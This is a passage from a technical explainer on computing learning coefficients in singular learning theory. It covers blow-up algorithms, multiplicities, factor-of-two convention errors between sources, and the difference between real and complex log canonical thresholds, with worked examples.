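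For the cusp, using 1/2 for λ overstates the penalty λ log n by (1/12) log n. With a million data points, this error is about 1.15, and it understates the probability that the model assigns to the data by a factor of about 3. Leaving out the Jacobian factor has the opposite effect, since it lowers the ratios.

### Algorithms that decide where to blow up

*Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (Hirose, 2023) organizes the charts as a tree. The original polynomial is the root, and each blow-up adds one branch per chart. This makes a missing chart visible, but the choice of which coordinates to blow up next remains.

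One rule, for a polynomial with two terms, is to divide out the common factor, pick the variable of lowest degree in each remaining term, and blow up where both variables are zero. Hirose reports that the rule fails to halt on some polynomials. K = x⁴y⁶ + z⁶ shows how this can happen:

1. The lowest-degree variables are x and z. Substituting z = xz gives x⁴(y⁶ + x²z⁶).
2. Inside the bracket, the lowest-degree variables are now y and x. Substituting y = xy gives x⁴ · x²(x⁴y⁶ + z⁶).

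The bracket is the original polynomial, so this branch never ends. The ratios for x after the first, third, fifth and seventh blow-ups are 1/2, 2/5, 3/8 and 4/11. They approach the correct λ, 1/3, but never reach it. Choosing y and z at the start gives 1/3, because the new coordinate has exponent 6 in K and 1 in the Jacobian factor.

Hirose's own rule chooses variables by how much their degrees differ between the two terms. He proves that it halts for nonnegative sums of two monomials and gives the exact threshold. For longer sums, the algorithm stops at a weaker condition than normal crossing form, so he presents the result as an upper bound, which a linear programme on the exponents can compute directly.

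Repeated substitution can also go on forever. Take K = ((1 − x)y − x)². The expression inside the square can serve as a coordinate, so λ = 1/2. A learner who doesn't notice this can keep replacing y, first with y + x, then y + x², then y + x³ and so on. After n substitutions K = ((1 − x)y − x^(n+1))², and the Newton polygon gives 1/2 + 1/(2n + 2), which is 1, 3/4, 2/3, 5/8 for n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and never reaches 1/2.

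The algorithm of Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues handles such cases by bounding the number of steps. If the polynomial has degree d_x in x and d_y in y, fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x steps are enough, and this bound is 5 here. If the polynomial still fails the test after that, the threshold is 1/m′, where m′ is the largest multiplicity of a root of the edge polynomial. In this example m′ = 2, so the algorithm returns 1/2. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues say that an earlier method, suggested in Paemurru's *Reading the log canonical threshold of a plane curve singularity* (2024), does not terminate for certain classes of polynomials.

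For the models covered by his formula ½(r + (d − r)/k), Kurumadani fixes the number of blow-ups in advance. One blow-up at the origin resolves the charts of the r ordinary parameters, and the charts of the degenerate parameters need k blow-ups in total. When the order-k change in the log-likelihood vanishes in some direction, he excludes the points these blow-ups leave unresolved and gives the minimum only over the remaining points.

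A short search found no forum question, correction or lecture note in which someone left out a chart or stopped blowing up too early. The closest record is Aoyagi's *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory* (2010), which notes that several earlier papers on learning models had reported only upper bounds. Those papers claimed bounds, so this doesn't show that they made errors. Aoyagi also uses a long chain of blow-ups to prove new upper bounds for a family of singularities that appears in neural networks and mixture models, and conjectures that these bounds are exact.

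## Misreading the minimum and the multiplicity

After finishing every chart, a learner still has to read λ and m correctly from the list of ratios (h_j + 1)/(2k_j).

A normal model with variance 1, mean xy², true mean 0 and a uniform prior on the unit square has K = x²y⁴/2, which is already in normal crossing form. The ratios are 1/2 for x and 1/4 for y, so λ = 1/4 and m = 1. A learner who adds the ratios gets λ = 3/4 instead, and one who takes the larger ratio gets 1/2.

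### Why the smallest ratio wins

The zeta function is

∫∫ x^(2z) y^(4z) dx dy = 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)),

with poles at −1/2 and −1/4. The largest pole is −1/4, which corresponds to the smallest ratio. The change of sign makes it easy to pick the wrong one.

The volume can be calculated exactly. Let t = √ε, so that K < ε means xy² < t. If y < √t, this holds for every x in the square, and if y is larger, it holds for x < t/y². So

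V = √t + ∫ t/y² dy (from √t to 1) = 2√t − t = 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2).

Both ratios appear as exponents, but the second term becomes negligible as ε shrinks. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the first term is 0.02 and the second subtracts only 0.0001, leaving a volume of 0.0199.

A product is small as soon as one of its factors is small enough. For K = x²y⁴ with |x| ≤ 1, the strip |y| < ε^(1/4) lies entirely inside the set K < ε, so the volume can't shrink faster than ε^(1/4). In the sum x² + y⁴, both terms have to be small, which requires |x| < ε^(1/2) and |y| < ε^(1/4), and the two widths multiply to ε^(3/4). Getting 3/4 as the learning coefficient of x²y⁴ is therefore a result of applying the sum rule to a product.

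Two rough bounds on λ rule out both wrong answers. If the lowest-degree term of K at a true parameter has degree N, and there are d parameters, then the local λ is at most d/N, by the same ball argument that gave the upper bound from the rank of the Hessian. It is also at least 1/N, which *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds* (2011) prove for complex functions by induction on the dimension, and which holds for real functions too. For x²y⁴, λ must be between 1/6 and 1/3, so it can't be 1/2 or 3/4.

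The mistake of adding thresholds across a product also appears in print. *Mobile Product and Zariski decomposition* (2013) considers the pair of functions x^h y^k and z over the complex numbers, where single monomials have the same thresholds as over the reals. The proof correctly adds the threshold of z, which is 1, to that of x^h y^k, because the variables are separate. But it gives the threshold of x^h y^k as (h + k)/(hk) = 1/h + 1/k, when it should be the smaller of 1/h and 1/k. For h = k = 1, this gives a total of 3 instead of 2. The error doesn't affect the proposition, which claims only that the total exceeds 1.

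### A model that needs both rules

Mixture models often combine a sum with a product. Let the data be the number of heads in two tosses of a fair coin. The model is two tosses of a single coin whose heads probability is ½ + a with probability 1 − τ and ½ + b with probability τ.

The distribution of the number of heads depends only on the averages of the heads probability and of its square. The model matches the truth when both of these are zero:

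s = (1 − τ)a + τb and (1 − τ)a² + τb².

Near τ = 0 we can use s as a coordinate in place of a. Substituting a = (s − τb)/(1 − τ) turns the second expression into τb²/(1 − τ) plus terms that contain s. By Lin's result on sums of squares, K has the same λ and m as

s² + τ²b⁴.

The sum rule adds the contribution from s to the contribution from the product, and the minimum applies only to the ratios within the product. At s = τ = b = 0 this gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Adding all three ratios would give 5/4, and taking the smallest of all three would give 1/4.

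For a mixture of H binomials whose true distribution has H₀ components, Kurumadani gives the upper bound (3H₀ + H − 2)/4 on the learning coefficient, provided H₀ is at most H and at most half the number of tosses. With H = 2 and H₀ = 1, this bound is also 3/4. His formula doesn't apply directly at τ = 0, a = b = 0, which he says needs further blow-ups, but the calculation above covers that point. Since the local learning coefficients at the other true parameters are 3/4 or 1, the bound is exact in this case.

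Near τ = ½, K has the same λ as s² + b⁴, which does not involve the mixing weight τ. Since τ has exponent 0 in every chart, it adds no ratio to the list. Recording its ratio as 0 would wrongly give λ = 0, and treating τ as an ordinary parameter that contributes 1/2 would wrongly give 5/4 again.

### Which true parameters count

The second minimum runs over the true parameters, and the first thing to get right is where they are. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* uses the one-variable example

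K(w) = (w + 1)²w⁴,

and places the true parameters at −1 and 1. But K(1) = 4, so w = 1 isn't a true parameter. A reader asked under the post, "Shouldn't the second singularity be at the point w=0?", and the reader was right. Carroll's local values, 1/2 and 1/4, are correct once the second belongs to w = 0, and so is his conclusion that λ = 1/4.

Carroll's next post, *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, explains what the minimum means for a Bayesian learner. The parameters w = 0 and w = −1 fit the data equally well, but the posterior puts more weight near w = 0, which has the lower local learning coefficient. Ignoring sampling noise, the weight is about 1.81 n^(−1/4) near w = 0 and about 1.77 n^(−1/2) near w = −1. The weight near w = 0 is therefore about 10 times larger at n = 10⁴ and about 100 times larger at n = 10⁸.

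Only true parameters, where K = 0, enter the minimum. Suppose K looks like s² near one local minimum and like 0.001 + w⁴ near another. The second has the smaller exponent, 1/4, but K is positive there, so λ = 1/2. With little data the posterior may still concentrate near the second, as Carroll shows in a similar example. With these numbers it does so up to about 1,900 data points, after which the extra loss of 0.001 per data point outweighs the flatter shape.

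True parameters outside the allowed region don't count either. Let K = (w − 1)²(w + 1)⁴, where w is a rate and can't be negative. The point w = −1 would give 1/4, but it is outside the allowed region, so λ = 1/2, the value from w = 1. The same check applies to each chart after a blow-up. In his proof, Lin keeps only the pieces of a chart that have positive volume over the allowed region. So a chart centred over an allowed point contributes nothing if the region doesn't approach the point from that chart's directions.

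### Typical and special true parameters

Consider a normal model with mean x(x² + y²) and true mean 0, so that, up to the factor ½,

K = x²(x² + y²)².

The true parameters form the y-axis, a smooth line with no crossing or cusp. Near a convenient point such as (0, 1), the bracket is close to 1, so K behaves like x² and the local learning coefficient is 1/2.

At the origin K has degree 6. The chart x = uv, y = u gives K = u⁶v²(1 + v²)² with Jacobian factor |u|, so the ratios are 2/6 = 1/3 for u and 1/2 for v. The other chart also gives 1/3. Therefore λ = 1/3, and the calculation at (0, 1) gave only an upper bound.

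The areas agree with an exponent of 1/3. On the square [−1, 1]², the set K < ε has area close to 7.29 ε^(1/3) − 4ε^(1/2). This area falls from 0.069 at ε = 10⁻⁶ to 0.00073 at ε = 10⁻¹², a factor of 95. An exponent of 1/3 would give a factor of 100, and an exponent of 1/2 a factor of 1,000. At ε = 10⁻¹², about half a percent of the set's area has |y| > ½, though that part of the square contains half of the true parameters.

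The local value at a true parameter is never greater than the values at true parameters close to it. For example, any neighbourhood of the origin, however small, contains other points of the y-axis together with small neighbourhoods of their own, so its volume is at least as large as theirs. A learner who has time for only one calculation should do it at the most degenerate point available, not the easiest one. The value at a special point needn't be strictly lower, though. In the binomial mixture, the crossing point τ = b = 0 has the same value as the points on one of the two lines through it.

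A typical parameter close to a special one can also be misleading. *Singular learning theory* has an exercise on this for the cubic model with true mean 0.001, where the true parameter is w = 0.1 and λ = 1/2. When ε falls from 5 × 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁵, the interval where K < ε shrinks by a factor of only 2.2, as it would with λ = 1/6. It shrinks by the expected factor of 10 when ε falls from 5 × 10⁻¹¹ to 5 × 10⁻¹³. In a later exercise, Furman points out the same effect in the free energy, which for small n behaves as if the true mean were exactly 0.

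### Local and global coefficients

People use "the learning coefficient" for both the local value at a point and the global value for the whole model. Choosing between models requires the global value.

The local learning coefficient is more useful than the global one for a trained neural network, because training ends at a single setting of the weights. Furman asks readers to explain why in Problem 9. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) proposes the local value as a measure of complexity for deep networks, introduces an estimator for it, and applies the estimator to linear networks with up to 100 million parameters.

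Quoting a local value as the model's λ is a mistake. The local value at a true parameter is an upper bound on λ, but at a minimum where K is positive it isn't a bound in either direction. In the example with 0.001 + w⁴, the local value at the false minimum is 1/4, while λ is 1/2.

### What the multiplicity counts

Kurumadani defines the multiplicity m as the largest number of coordinates that attain λ at a single point. Each part of this definition rules out a different miscount.

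The coordinates have to attain λ, not just tie with one another. Carroll extends his one-variable example to

K = (w₁ + 1)²w₁⁴w₂².

Near (0, 0) the ratios are 1/4 and 1/2, so the local value is 1/4 with multiplicity 1. Near (−1, 0) both ratios are 1/2, so the local value is 1/2 with multiplicity 2. The global pair is therefore λ = 1/4 and m = 1. Later in the same post, he writes that "the global multiplicity is the maximum multiplicity over" the charts. Taken literally, this gives m = 2, but the maximum should run only over the charts that attain λ. With a million data points, the correct penalty (1/4) log n is about 3.5, and using m = 2 would wrongly subtract 2.6 from it.

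The multiplicity m is the largest number of minimum-ratio factors that vanish at the same point. In K = x²(1 − x)²y², all three factors have ratio 1/2, but x and 1 − x are never zero at the same point, so m = 2.

Adding multiplicities over charts or points is also a mistake. *An asymptotic approximation of the marginal likelihood for general Markov models*, a 2010 paper on tree-shaped models with hidden variables, splits the integral into finitely many integrals over small neighbourhoods and adds the results. A second neighbourhood with the same exponents therefore increases the constant c in front of ε^λ but doesn't change the power of the logarithm. For K = w²(w − 1)², the true parameters w = 0 and w = 1 both have ratio 1/2, and the volume is about 4√ε with no logarithm, so m = 1, not 2.

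After a blow-up, two charts often show the same curve. In Kurumadani's table of charts for the binomial mixture with weights near ½, the value 3/4 appears in two charts. Both describe the same exceptional set in different coordinates, and he correctly gives the multiplicity as 1. I found no public example of a learner adding m across charts.

When several points share the smallest λ, the multiplicity is the largest m among them. Lin orders the pairs (λ, m) accordingly. If two pairs have the same λ, the one with the larger m counts as smaller because it gives the smaller value of λ log n − (m − 1) log log n. For K = x²y², a calculation at (1, 0) gives the right λ, 1/2, but m = 1. Only the origin gives m = 2. Since m counts coordinates at one point, it can't exceed the number of parameters, and this bound allows the values from 7 to 11 in the fifteen-parameter polynomial.

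### The logarithm that hides the exponent

The volume for K = x²y² already appeared in the Hessian example, and a short integral gives it. On the unit square, K < ε means xy < t, where t = √ε. If x < t, every y satisfies this, which contributes an area of t. For larger x, y has to be below t/x. Hence

V = t + ∫ t/x dx (from t to 1) = t(1 + log(1/t)).

Each factor of ten in x contributes equally to the integral. The range from 0.1 to 1 contributes 2.3t, the range from 0.01 to 0.1 contributes another 2.3t, and so on down to x = t. The logarithm comes from the number of these ranges. For x²y⁴, the area is instead concentrated where y is near √t.

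Furman asks for this formula in Problem 5 of his set, for a model whose mean is a product of powers. If the two exponents are equal, K = x^(2k)y^(2k), and the same calculation with t = ε^(1/(2k)) gives V = ε^λ(1 + λ log(1/ε)), where λ = 1/(2k).

A learner who checks λ = 1/2 for x²y² numerically may now reject the right answer. The apparent exponent is the slope of log V against log ε, which works out as

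½ · log(1/t)/(1 + log(1/t)).

| ε | V | Apparent exponent | V/√ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.056 | 0.41 | 5.6 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.0010 | 0.45 | 10.2 |
| 10⁻¹² | 0.000015 | 0.47 | 14.8 |

For K = x²y², the slope of log V against log ε approaches 1/2 very slowly, and is not within 0.01 of it until ε is about 10⁻⁴³. Near ε = 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ the slope is 5/12, the learning coefficient of the cusp, so someone who measured it only there could mistake 5/12 for the answer. The ratio log V / log ε is even less accurate, at 0.31 for ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.40 for ε = 10⁻¹². With three tied coordinates, K = x²y²z², the slope at ε = 10⁻¹² is only 0.43.

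The last column gives a better test, which is to divide V by ε^λ for the λ under test and see how the quotient changes as ε shrinks. If λ is right, the quotient approaches a constant when m = 1, and when m = 2 it grows by a fixed amount each time ε falls by a fixed factor, here by 4.6 for each factor of 10⁴. If the λ under test is too large, the quotient eventually grows like a power of 1/ε, and if it is too small, the quotient falls to zero.

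## Gaining or losing a factor of two

In the comments under *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a reader questioned a formula that recovers the dimension of a model from two volumes. Computing it by hand, the reader had got 2/log(a). Carroll replied that the printed formula was a typo and gave a corrected one:

λ = 2 lim log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a, as ε → 0.

Here V(ε) is the volume of the set where K < ε, and a is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The new version multiplies the logarithm of the volume ratio by the reader's factor, 2/log a, so the misprinted version may have omitted it. The reader replied that the formula now made sense.

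The correction, though, sets λ equal to an expression for the dimension. For K = w², the set K < ε is the interval |w| < √ε, so V(ε) = 2√ε and V(aε)/V(ε) = √a. Dividing log √a by log a gives λ = 1/2. For example, V falls from 0.02 at ε = 10⁻⁴ to 0.002 at ε = 10⁻⁶, and log 0.1/log 0.01 = 1/2. The correction's factor of 2 changes the result to 1, which is the number of parameters and equals 2λ.

Carroll's post now labels both formulas correctly. The one with the 2 gives d₁, the number of parameters that aren't free, and the one without it gives λ. Only his reply in the thread still uses λ in the formula with the 2. Someone who followed the reply and used λ = 1 in the free energy would calculate a penalty of 13.8 for this one-parameter model at a million data points, instead of 6.9.

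Loose wording makes this mistake easier to make. Carroll's summary calls λ the correct measure of effective dimensionality, but in his own example, K = w⁴, λ is 1/4 and the effective dimensionality is 2λ = 1/2. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (2020), whose volume argument he follows, calls λ the correct way to count the effective number of parameters. By that count, a regular model with one parameter would have half an effective parameter. The reader in the thread also wrote of "the number of effective parameters λ" when asking whether more effective parameters mean a smaller region of low K. They do, whether the number is λ or 2λ.

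### Constants multiply K, conventions multiply λ

Learners hear early on that constant factors don't matter. This is true of a factor in front of K, which only rescales ε and so changes the size of the volume but not its exponent.

Multiplying K by a constant c replaces nK with cnK in the free energy, as if there were cn data points instead of n. The penalty λ log n becomes λ log(cn) = λ log n + λ log c, so it changes only by a constant. If c = 1/2, from the ½ in squared error, and λ = 1/2, that constant is about −0.35. Changing the noise variance of a normal model also only rescales K, so it has the same kind of effect.

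Squaring K halves λ, because the set where K² < ε is the set where K < √ε, which has volume V(√ε).

In a reply in the same thread, Carroll compares w²/10, which has a small coefficient, with w⁴, which has a high exponent. He points out that the exponent matters far more near the minimum. The interval where w²/10 < ε has half-width √(10ε), and the interval where w⁴ < ε has half-width ε^(1/4). The half-widths are equal at ε = 0.01, but at ε = 10⁻⁸ the second is about 32 times the first.

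The 2 in the volume formula is a different kind of constant, because it multiplies λ itself. No limit removes it.

### Where the factor enters

There are several places to pick up or drop a 2 without making any error in the geometry:

- **λ or the effective dimension.** For K = w², λ is 1/2 and 2λ is 1.
- **Exponents written 2k or k.** K = w⁶ has k = 3 and λ = 1/(2k) = 1/6, but putting 6 in place of k gives 1/12.
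- **The threshold of f or of K = f².** The function w³ has threshold 1/3, and its square w⁶ has threshold 1/6.
- **Distance or squared distance.** The interval |w| < ε has length 2ε, with exponent 1, but the interval w² < ε has length 2√ε, with exponent 1/2.
- **The threshold of one function or of a set.** For the mean (x, y), the function x² + y² has threshold 1, while the set {x, y} has threshold 2 in a common convention.
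- **Two versions of the Bayesian information criterion.** The penalty for one regular parameter is ½ log n here, but log n in the version most statistical software reports, which doubles the whole expression.

The second item affects people who move between sources. Carroll writes K as w^(2k) and uses the rule 1/(2k). Lin writes a monomial with plain exponents κ and Jacobian exponents τ, and takes the minimum of (τ + 1)/κ. The two rules agree, since κ = 2k. But for w⁶, a learner who puts κ = 6 into 1/(2k) counts the 2 twice, and one who puts k = 3 into 1/κ omits it.

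*Geometry of fibers of the multiplication map of deep linear neural networks* (2024) defines the threshold of any analytic function F at a point as the supremum of the numbers s for which |F|^(−s) has a finite integral near that point. For F = w³ the integral is finite when s < 1/3, and for F = w⁶ it is finite when s < 1/6. Both calculations are correct, but the learning coefficient is the threshold of K, not of the difference between the model's output and the true output, which most people would naturally write down first.

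*Learning Capacity* (2023) contains both p/2 and p as values for the threshold of a model with p parameters. One passage compares the threshold with p/2. An intuitive remark considers a thin shell around a sphere in p dimensions, lets the radius ε go to zero, and concludes that the threshold is p. The exponent p is correct when ε is the radius, since a ball of radius ε has volume proportional to ε^p. But in a regular model K grows like the square of the distance from its minimum, so the set where K < ε is a ball (in suitable coordinates) of radius proportional to √ε, and its volume is proportional to ε^(p/2). The paper also uses K for the threshold, so a reader who skims it can easily miss which quantity is small.

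### Lin's convention for sets of functions

Lin's treatment is the most likely source of a doubled λ for someone following the algebraic literature. It is correct, but it defines two thresholds with the same name and relates them by a theorem.

The learning coefficient is the threshold of K, from the zeta function with K^(−z). For a set of functions f₁, …, f_r, Lin instead uses

ζ(z) = ∫ (f₁² + … + f_r²)^(−z/2) φ(w) dw,

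and calls its smallest pole the real log canonical threshold of the ideal the functions generate (all their combinations with analytic coefficients). His theorem assumes that K lies between two positive constant multiples of f₁² + … + f_r². If K then has learning coefficient λ and multiplicity m, the ideal has threshold 2λ and multiplicity m. So λ is half of the ideal's threshold, and m needs no halving.

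The factor of two follows by substitution. Up to constants, the sum of squares is K, so the integrand is K^(−z/2). Its integral has a pole at z = 2λ exactly when the integral of K^(−z) has one at z = λ, and rescaling z doesn't change the order of a pole.

With the exponent −z/2, the set containing only f has the same threshold as f, because (f²)^(−z/2) = |f|^(−z). Lin's choice therefore extends the usual definition from one function to several, and the squares are there only to combine the functions. As a result, a model has two natural thresholds. In the normal model with mean (x, y) and true mean (0, 0), the set {x, y} has threshold 2, while the single function x² + y² has threshold 1, which is λ.

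*Useful Facts about RLCT* (Lin, 2012) gives three equivalent definitions of the threshold λ of an ideal. In the first, λ is the smallest pole of a zeta function with the power −z/2. In the other two, the volume of the set where f₁² + … + f_r² ≤ t scales as t^(λ/2), up to logarithms, and the integral of exp(−N(f₁² + … + f_r²)) scales as N^(−λ/2). A reader who copies this λ into the formula λ log n doubles the penalty. The notes later write λ_q for the learning coefficient at a true distribution q and state that the threshold of the ideal is 2λ_q. For a normal model, the ideal is generated by the differences between the model's means and covariances and the true ones. The cubic model with true mean 0 therefore gives the ideal of w³, which has threshold 1/3, so λ_q = 1/6.

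Later papers use the same convention. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (2025) writes ℓ for the ideal's threshold, which keeps the letter λ free. In one of its examples, a linear subspace of codimension c, the functions are c of the coordinates. The Newton polyhedron consists of the points with non-negative coordinates whose first c coordinates sum to at least 1. The diagonal enters it at (1/c, …, 1/c), so the threshold is c and λ is c/2. In *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, the local learning coefficient is also half the first entry of the pair that the paper calls the real log canonical threshold.

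You can sometimes tell which convention was used from the size of the number. Lin's thresholds can be as large as d, the number of parameters, whereas λ can't exceed d/2 if the prior is positive at a true parameter inside the allowed region. For example, the ideal of x and y² has threshold 1 + 1/2 = 3/2. In a two-parameter model this is too large to be λ, which is 3/4. A value below d/2 could come from either convention.

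### Mixing conventions partway through

If a learner uses Lin's convention from start to finish, the answer is 2λ, and halving it gives the correct value. The sum and product rules hold in both conventions, so a learner can't detect the mistake by checking either rule. Mixing the two conventions is worse, because the result is then not a fixed multiple of λ.

For example, in the mixture of two binomials from the previous section, K behaves like s² + τ²b⁴ near the crossing point, so λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. In Lin's convention the functions are s and τb², with thresholds 1 and 1/2. These add to 3/2, which is 2λ. A learner who remembers that a regular parameter contributes 1/2, but reads the other contribution off τb² without squaring it, gets 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, which is neither λ nor 2λ.

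The same confusion can arise with Newton polygons, because squaring a function doubles its polygon. For a normal model with mean xy², the function xy² gives the point (1, 2) and K gives (2, 4). The diagonal enters the first region at height 2 and the second at height 4, which gives 1/2 and 1/4. The learning coefficient is 1/4, the value from K.

A discrepancy of 2 isn't always a matter of convention, though. For a normal model with mean x + y and true mean 0, K = (x + y)²/2 has λ = 1/2, because x + y can serve as a coordinate. The polygon of K gives 1, which looks like 2λ but is only an upper bound on λ, because the edge polynomial (1 + z)² has a double root and the diagonal enters at height 1. Lin uses x + y as his example of a function that passes the usual nondegeneracy condition while the ideal it generates fails the corresponding one. Halving the polygon's answer happens to give the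 right λ here, but for the model with mean xy² it would give 1/8 instead of 1/4.

### A forum post with the exponent d/2

*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a forum post about a hackathon project, introduces the learning coefficient through the probability that randomly chosen weights have a loss within ε of the best. It writes this probability as ε^(d/2), with d/2 instead of d "for technical reasons". As in the example K = w², loss usually grows quadratically away from a minimum, so a loss within ε confines each effective parameter to a range of width about √ε, and d of them give ε^(d/2). The post then describes the learning coefficient as the number of weights one would have to guess correctly, which fits d, not d/2.

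The factor of two matters when comparing a measurement with a prediction. The project trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime and estimated the learning coefficient by sampling. The estimates grew almost exactly linearly with the prime, at about double the rate predicted for a network with a single circuit (one self-contained mechanism for doing the addition). The post suggests that the sampler was exploring solutions that use two circuits at once, which may be right. But the post calls the predicted quantity an effective dimensionality, while the sampling estimator it builds on, from *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimates λ. If the prediction was for λ, the gap is a factor of two, as reported. If it was for 2λ, the gap is a factor of four once both quantities are expressed as λ, and two circuits would explain only a factor of two.

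### Testing a convention with one parameter

You can check which convention a source uses in a line or two by applying its definition to a regular model with one parameter, such as the normal model with mean w and true mean 0. This model's learning coefficient is 1/2, because the Bayesian information criterion penalizes one parameter by ½ log n. If the definition gives 1/2, the source's number is λ, and if it gives 1, the number is 2λ and has to be halved.

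| Definition under test | What goes in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent of ε in the volume of the set K < ε | w² | 1/2 |
| Ratio of logarithms with a 2 in front | w² | 1 |
| Smallest pole with K^(−z) | w² | 1/2 |
| Smallest pole with (sum of squares)^(−z/2) | w | 1 |
| Integrability threshold of K | w² | 1/2 |
| Integrability threshold of the output difference | w | 1 |
| Exponent of the radius of a ball | distance from 0 | 1 |
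| The d in ε^(d/2) | w² | 1 |

The middle column is part of the test because the same definition of a threshold gives 1/2 for w² and 1 for w. A result of 1/4 points to a different mistake, which is putting an exponent that already includes the factor of 2 into a formula that multiplies by 2 again.

A model with one regular parameter is a better check for a factor-of-two error than a model with two. With two regular parameters, λ is 1 and 2λ is 2, and a learner who half remembers that "a regular parameter counts as one" may accept the 1 for the wrong reason.

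The test also works on software. For K = w² and a flat prior, the posterior without sampling noise is proportional to exp(−nw²), so it is normal with variance 1/(2n). The average of nK under this posterior is n · 1/(2n) = 1/2 for every n. An estimator of λ based on this average should return about 0.5 on this model, and one that returns about 1 is computing the effective dimension instead.

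## Using the complex threshold in place of the real one

Searching for the real log canonical threshold mostly turns up texts on the log canonical threshold, without the word "real". That number is defined for polynomials whose variables may be complex, as in *IMPANGA lecture notes on log canonical thresholds*, a standard introduction. Jaudon (2026) writes in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs* that the real version has received comparatively little attention in geometry, although Bayesian statistics depends on it.

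A learner who takes a value from the complex literature can get the wrong λ even for a regular model. Let a three-dimensional normal model have identity covariance, mean (x, y, z) and true mean (0, 0, 0). Up to the factor ½,

K = x² + y² + z².

The learning coefficient is 3/2, half the number of parameters, but the complex threshold of the same polynomial is 1. With a million data points, using the complex threshold gives a penalty λ log n of 13.8 instead of the correct 20.7.

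Miki Aoyagi warns in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory* (2025) that complex thresholds are always less than one while real ones need not be. Her earlier paper *Learning Coefficient in Bayesian Estimation of Restricted Boltzmann Machine* contains the same warning. More precisely, the complex threshold of a single polynomial is at most 1, and it equals 1 for K = x² + y² + z².

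### A factor with no real zeros

The real and complex calculations use the same blow-up. In the chart x = u, y = uv, z = uw,

K = u²(1 + v² + w²), with Jacobian factor u².

The ratio for u is 3/2, as for any sum of three squares. When v and w are real, the bracket is at least 1, so it contributes no ratio and λ = 3/2. When they may be complex, the bracket vanishes at points such as v = i, w = 0. Near such points it can serve as a coordinate, with exponent 1 in K and 0 in the Jacobian factor, so its ratio is 1. The complex threshold is the smaller of the two ratios, 1.

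The complex definition uses |K|^(2z) in the zeta function instead of K^z because each complex coordinate has two real dimensions. The extra 2 cancels, so each coordinate gives the same ratio in both calculations. The calculations differ only in which factors they include.

The complex threshold is at most 1 because a nonconstant polynomial in d complex variables vanishes on a set of dimension d − 1. Near a typical point of that set, the polynomial is the N-th power of one coordinate times a nonvanishing function, which gives the ratio 1/N. A real polynomial can vanish on a much smaller real set. Here, K's only real zero is the origin. In *On real log canonical thresholds*, Saito (2007) calls a function "exceptional" when its real zero set has codimension greater than 1. Only exceptional functions can have a real threshold above 1.

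The sum rule also changes over the complex numbers. For K₁(x) + K₂(y) in separate variables, the complex threshold is the smaller of 1 and the sum of the two thresholds. The rule changes because complex squares can cancel each other, as in x² + y² = 0 when y = ix, while real squares can't.

This cap makes the complex threshold of K nearly useless for models with many parameters. If the Hessian has rank 2 or more at a true parameter, then by the splitting lemma K can be written as at least two squares plus a remainder, so the complex threshold there is exactly 1, whether the rank is 2 or 2,000. But the local λ is at least half the rank, so the complex threshold is too small whenever the rank is 3 or more.

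### Why two parameters hide the mistake

The regular model with mean (x, y) has K = x² + y² up to a factor of ½, and its real and complex thresholds are both 1. A learner who tests a method on this model can't tell which threshold the method computes unless the test includes the multiplicity m.

Over the complex numbers, K = x² + y² factors as (x + iy)(x − iy). Taking the two factors as coordinates puts K in complex normal crossing form with two equal ratios, so m = 2. Over the real numbers, only the exceptional set contributes a ratio, so m = 1. Jaudon gives the same example of equal thresholds with different pole orders.

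| Parameters in a regular model | λ | m | Complex threshold of K | Complex multiplicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In two variables, the real and complex thresholds always agree, at least near a real true parameter. The real threshold is 1/δ when no real root of an edge polynomial of the Newton polygon has multiplicity greater than δ. For the complex threshold, the same condition must hold for all roots. Non-real roots come in conjugate pairs, and a pair of roots, each of multiplicity k, makes its edge long enough that δ is at least k. Non-real roots therefore always satisfy the condition, so coordinates that give the real threshold also give the complex one.

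But using the global complex threshold can still give the wrong answer with two variables. In *Classification of real hyperplane singularities by real log canonical thresholds*, Dimitra Kosta and Daniel Windisch consider the function xy(y² + 1)². Its real threshold is 1 with multiplicity 2, from the crossing at the origin. Over the complex numbers it vanishes to second order at y = i and y = −i, so its global complex threshold is 1/2. For a normal model with this function as its mean and a true mean of 0, K is a multiple of the function's square, so λ = 1/2, while the global complex threshold of K is 1/4. Calculating the complex threshold only near the origin gives the right answer for this model, but not for x² + y² + z².

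### A singular model with three parameters

Suppose a normal model with variance 1 has mean x² + y² + z², and the true mean is 0. Up to the factor ½,

K = (x² + y² + z²)² = u⁴(1 + v² + w²)²,

again with Jacobian factor u². The ratio for u is 3/4 and the bracket would contribute 1/2, so λ = 3/4 and the complex threshold is 1/2. The set K < ε is a ball of radius ε^(1/4), whose volume is proportional to ε^(3/4).

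The wrong value is harder to spot here than in the regular model. Both numbers are below 1, and both satisfy the earlier bounds 1/4 ≤ λ ≤ 3/4 for a polynomial whose lowest-degree term has degree 4. For the general case (x² + y² + z²)^k, Jaudon gives a real threshold of 3/(2k) and a complex threshold of 1/k.

Step 1 of the procedure can also change the complex threshold, because it compares K with its replacement only at real parameters. The three functions below are all comparable to (x² + y² + z²)² near the origin, so they have the same λ.

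| K, up to the factor ½ | Mean of the normal model | λ | Complex threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x² + y² + z²)² | x² + y² + z² | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| (x² + y² + z²)² + x⁶ + y⁶ + z⁶ | (x² + y² + z², x³, y³, z³) | 3/4 | 2/3 |
| x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ | (x², y², z²) | 3/4 | 3/4 |

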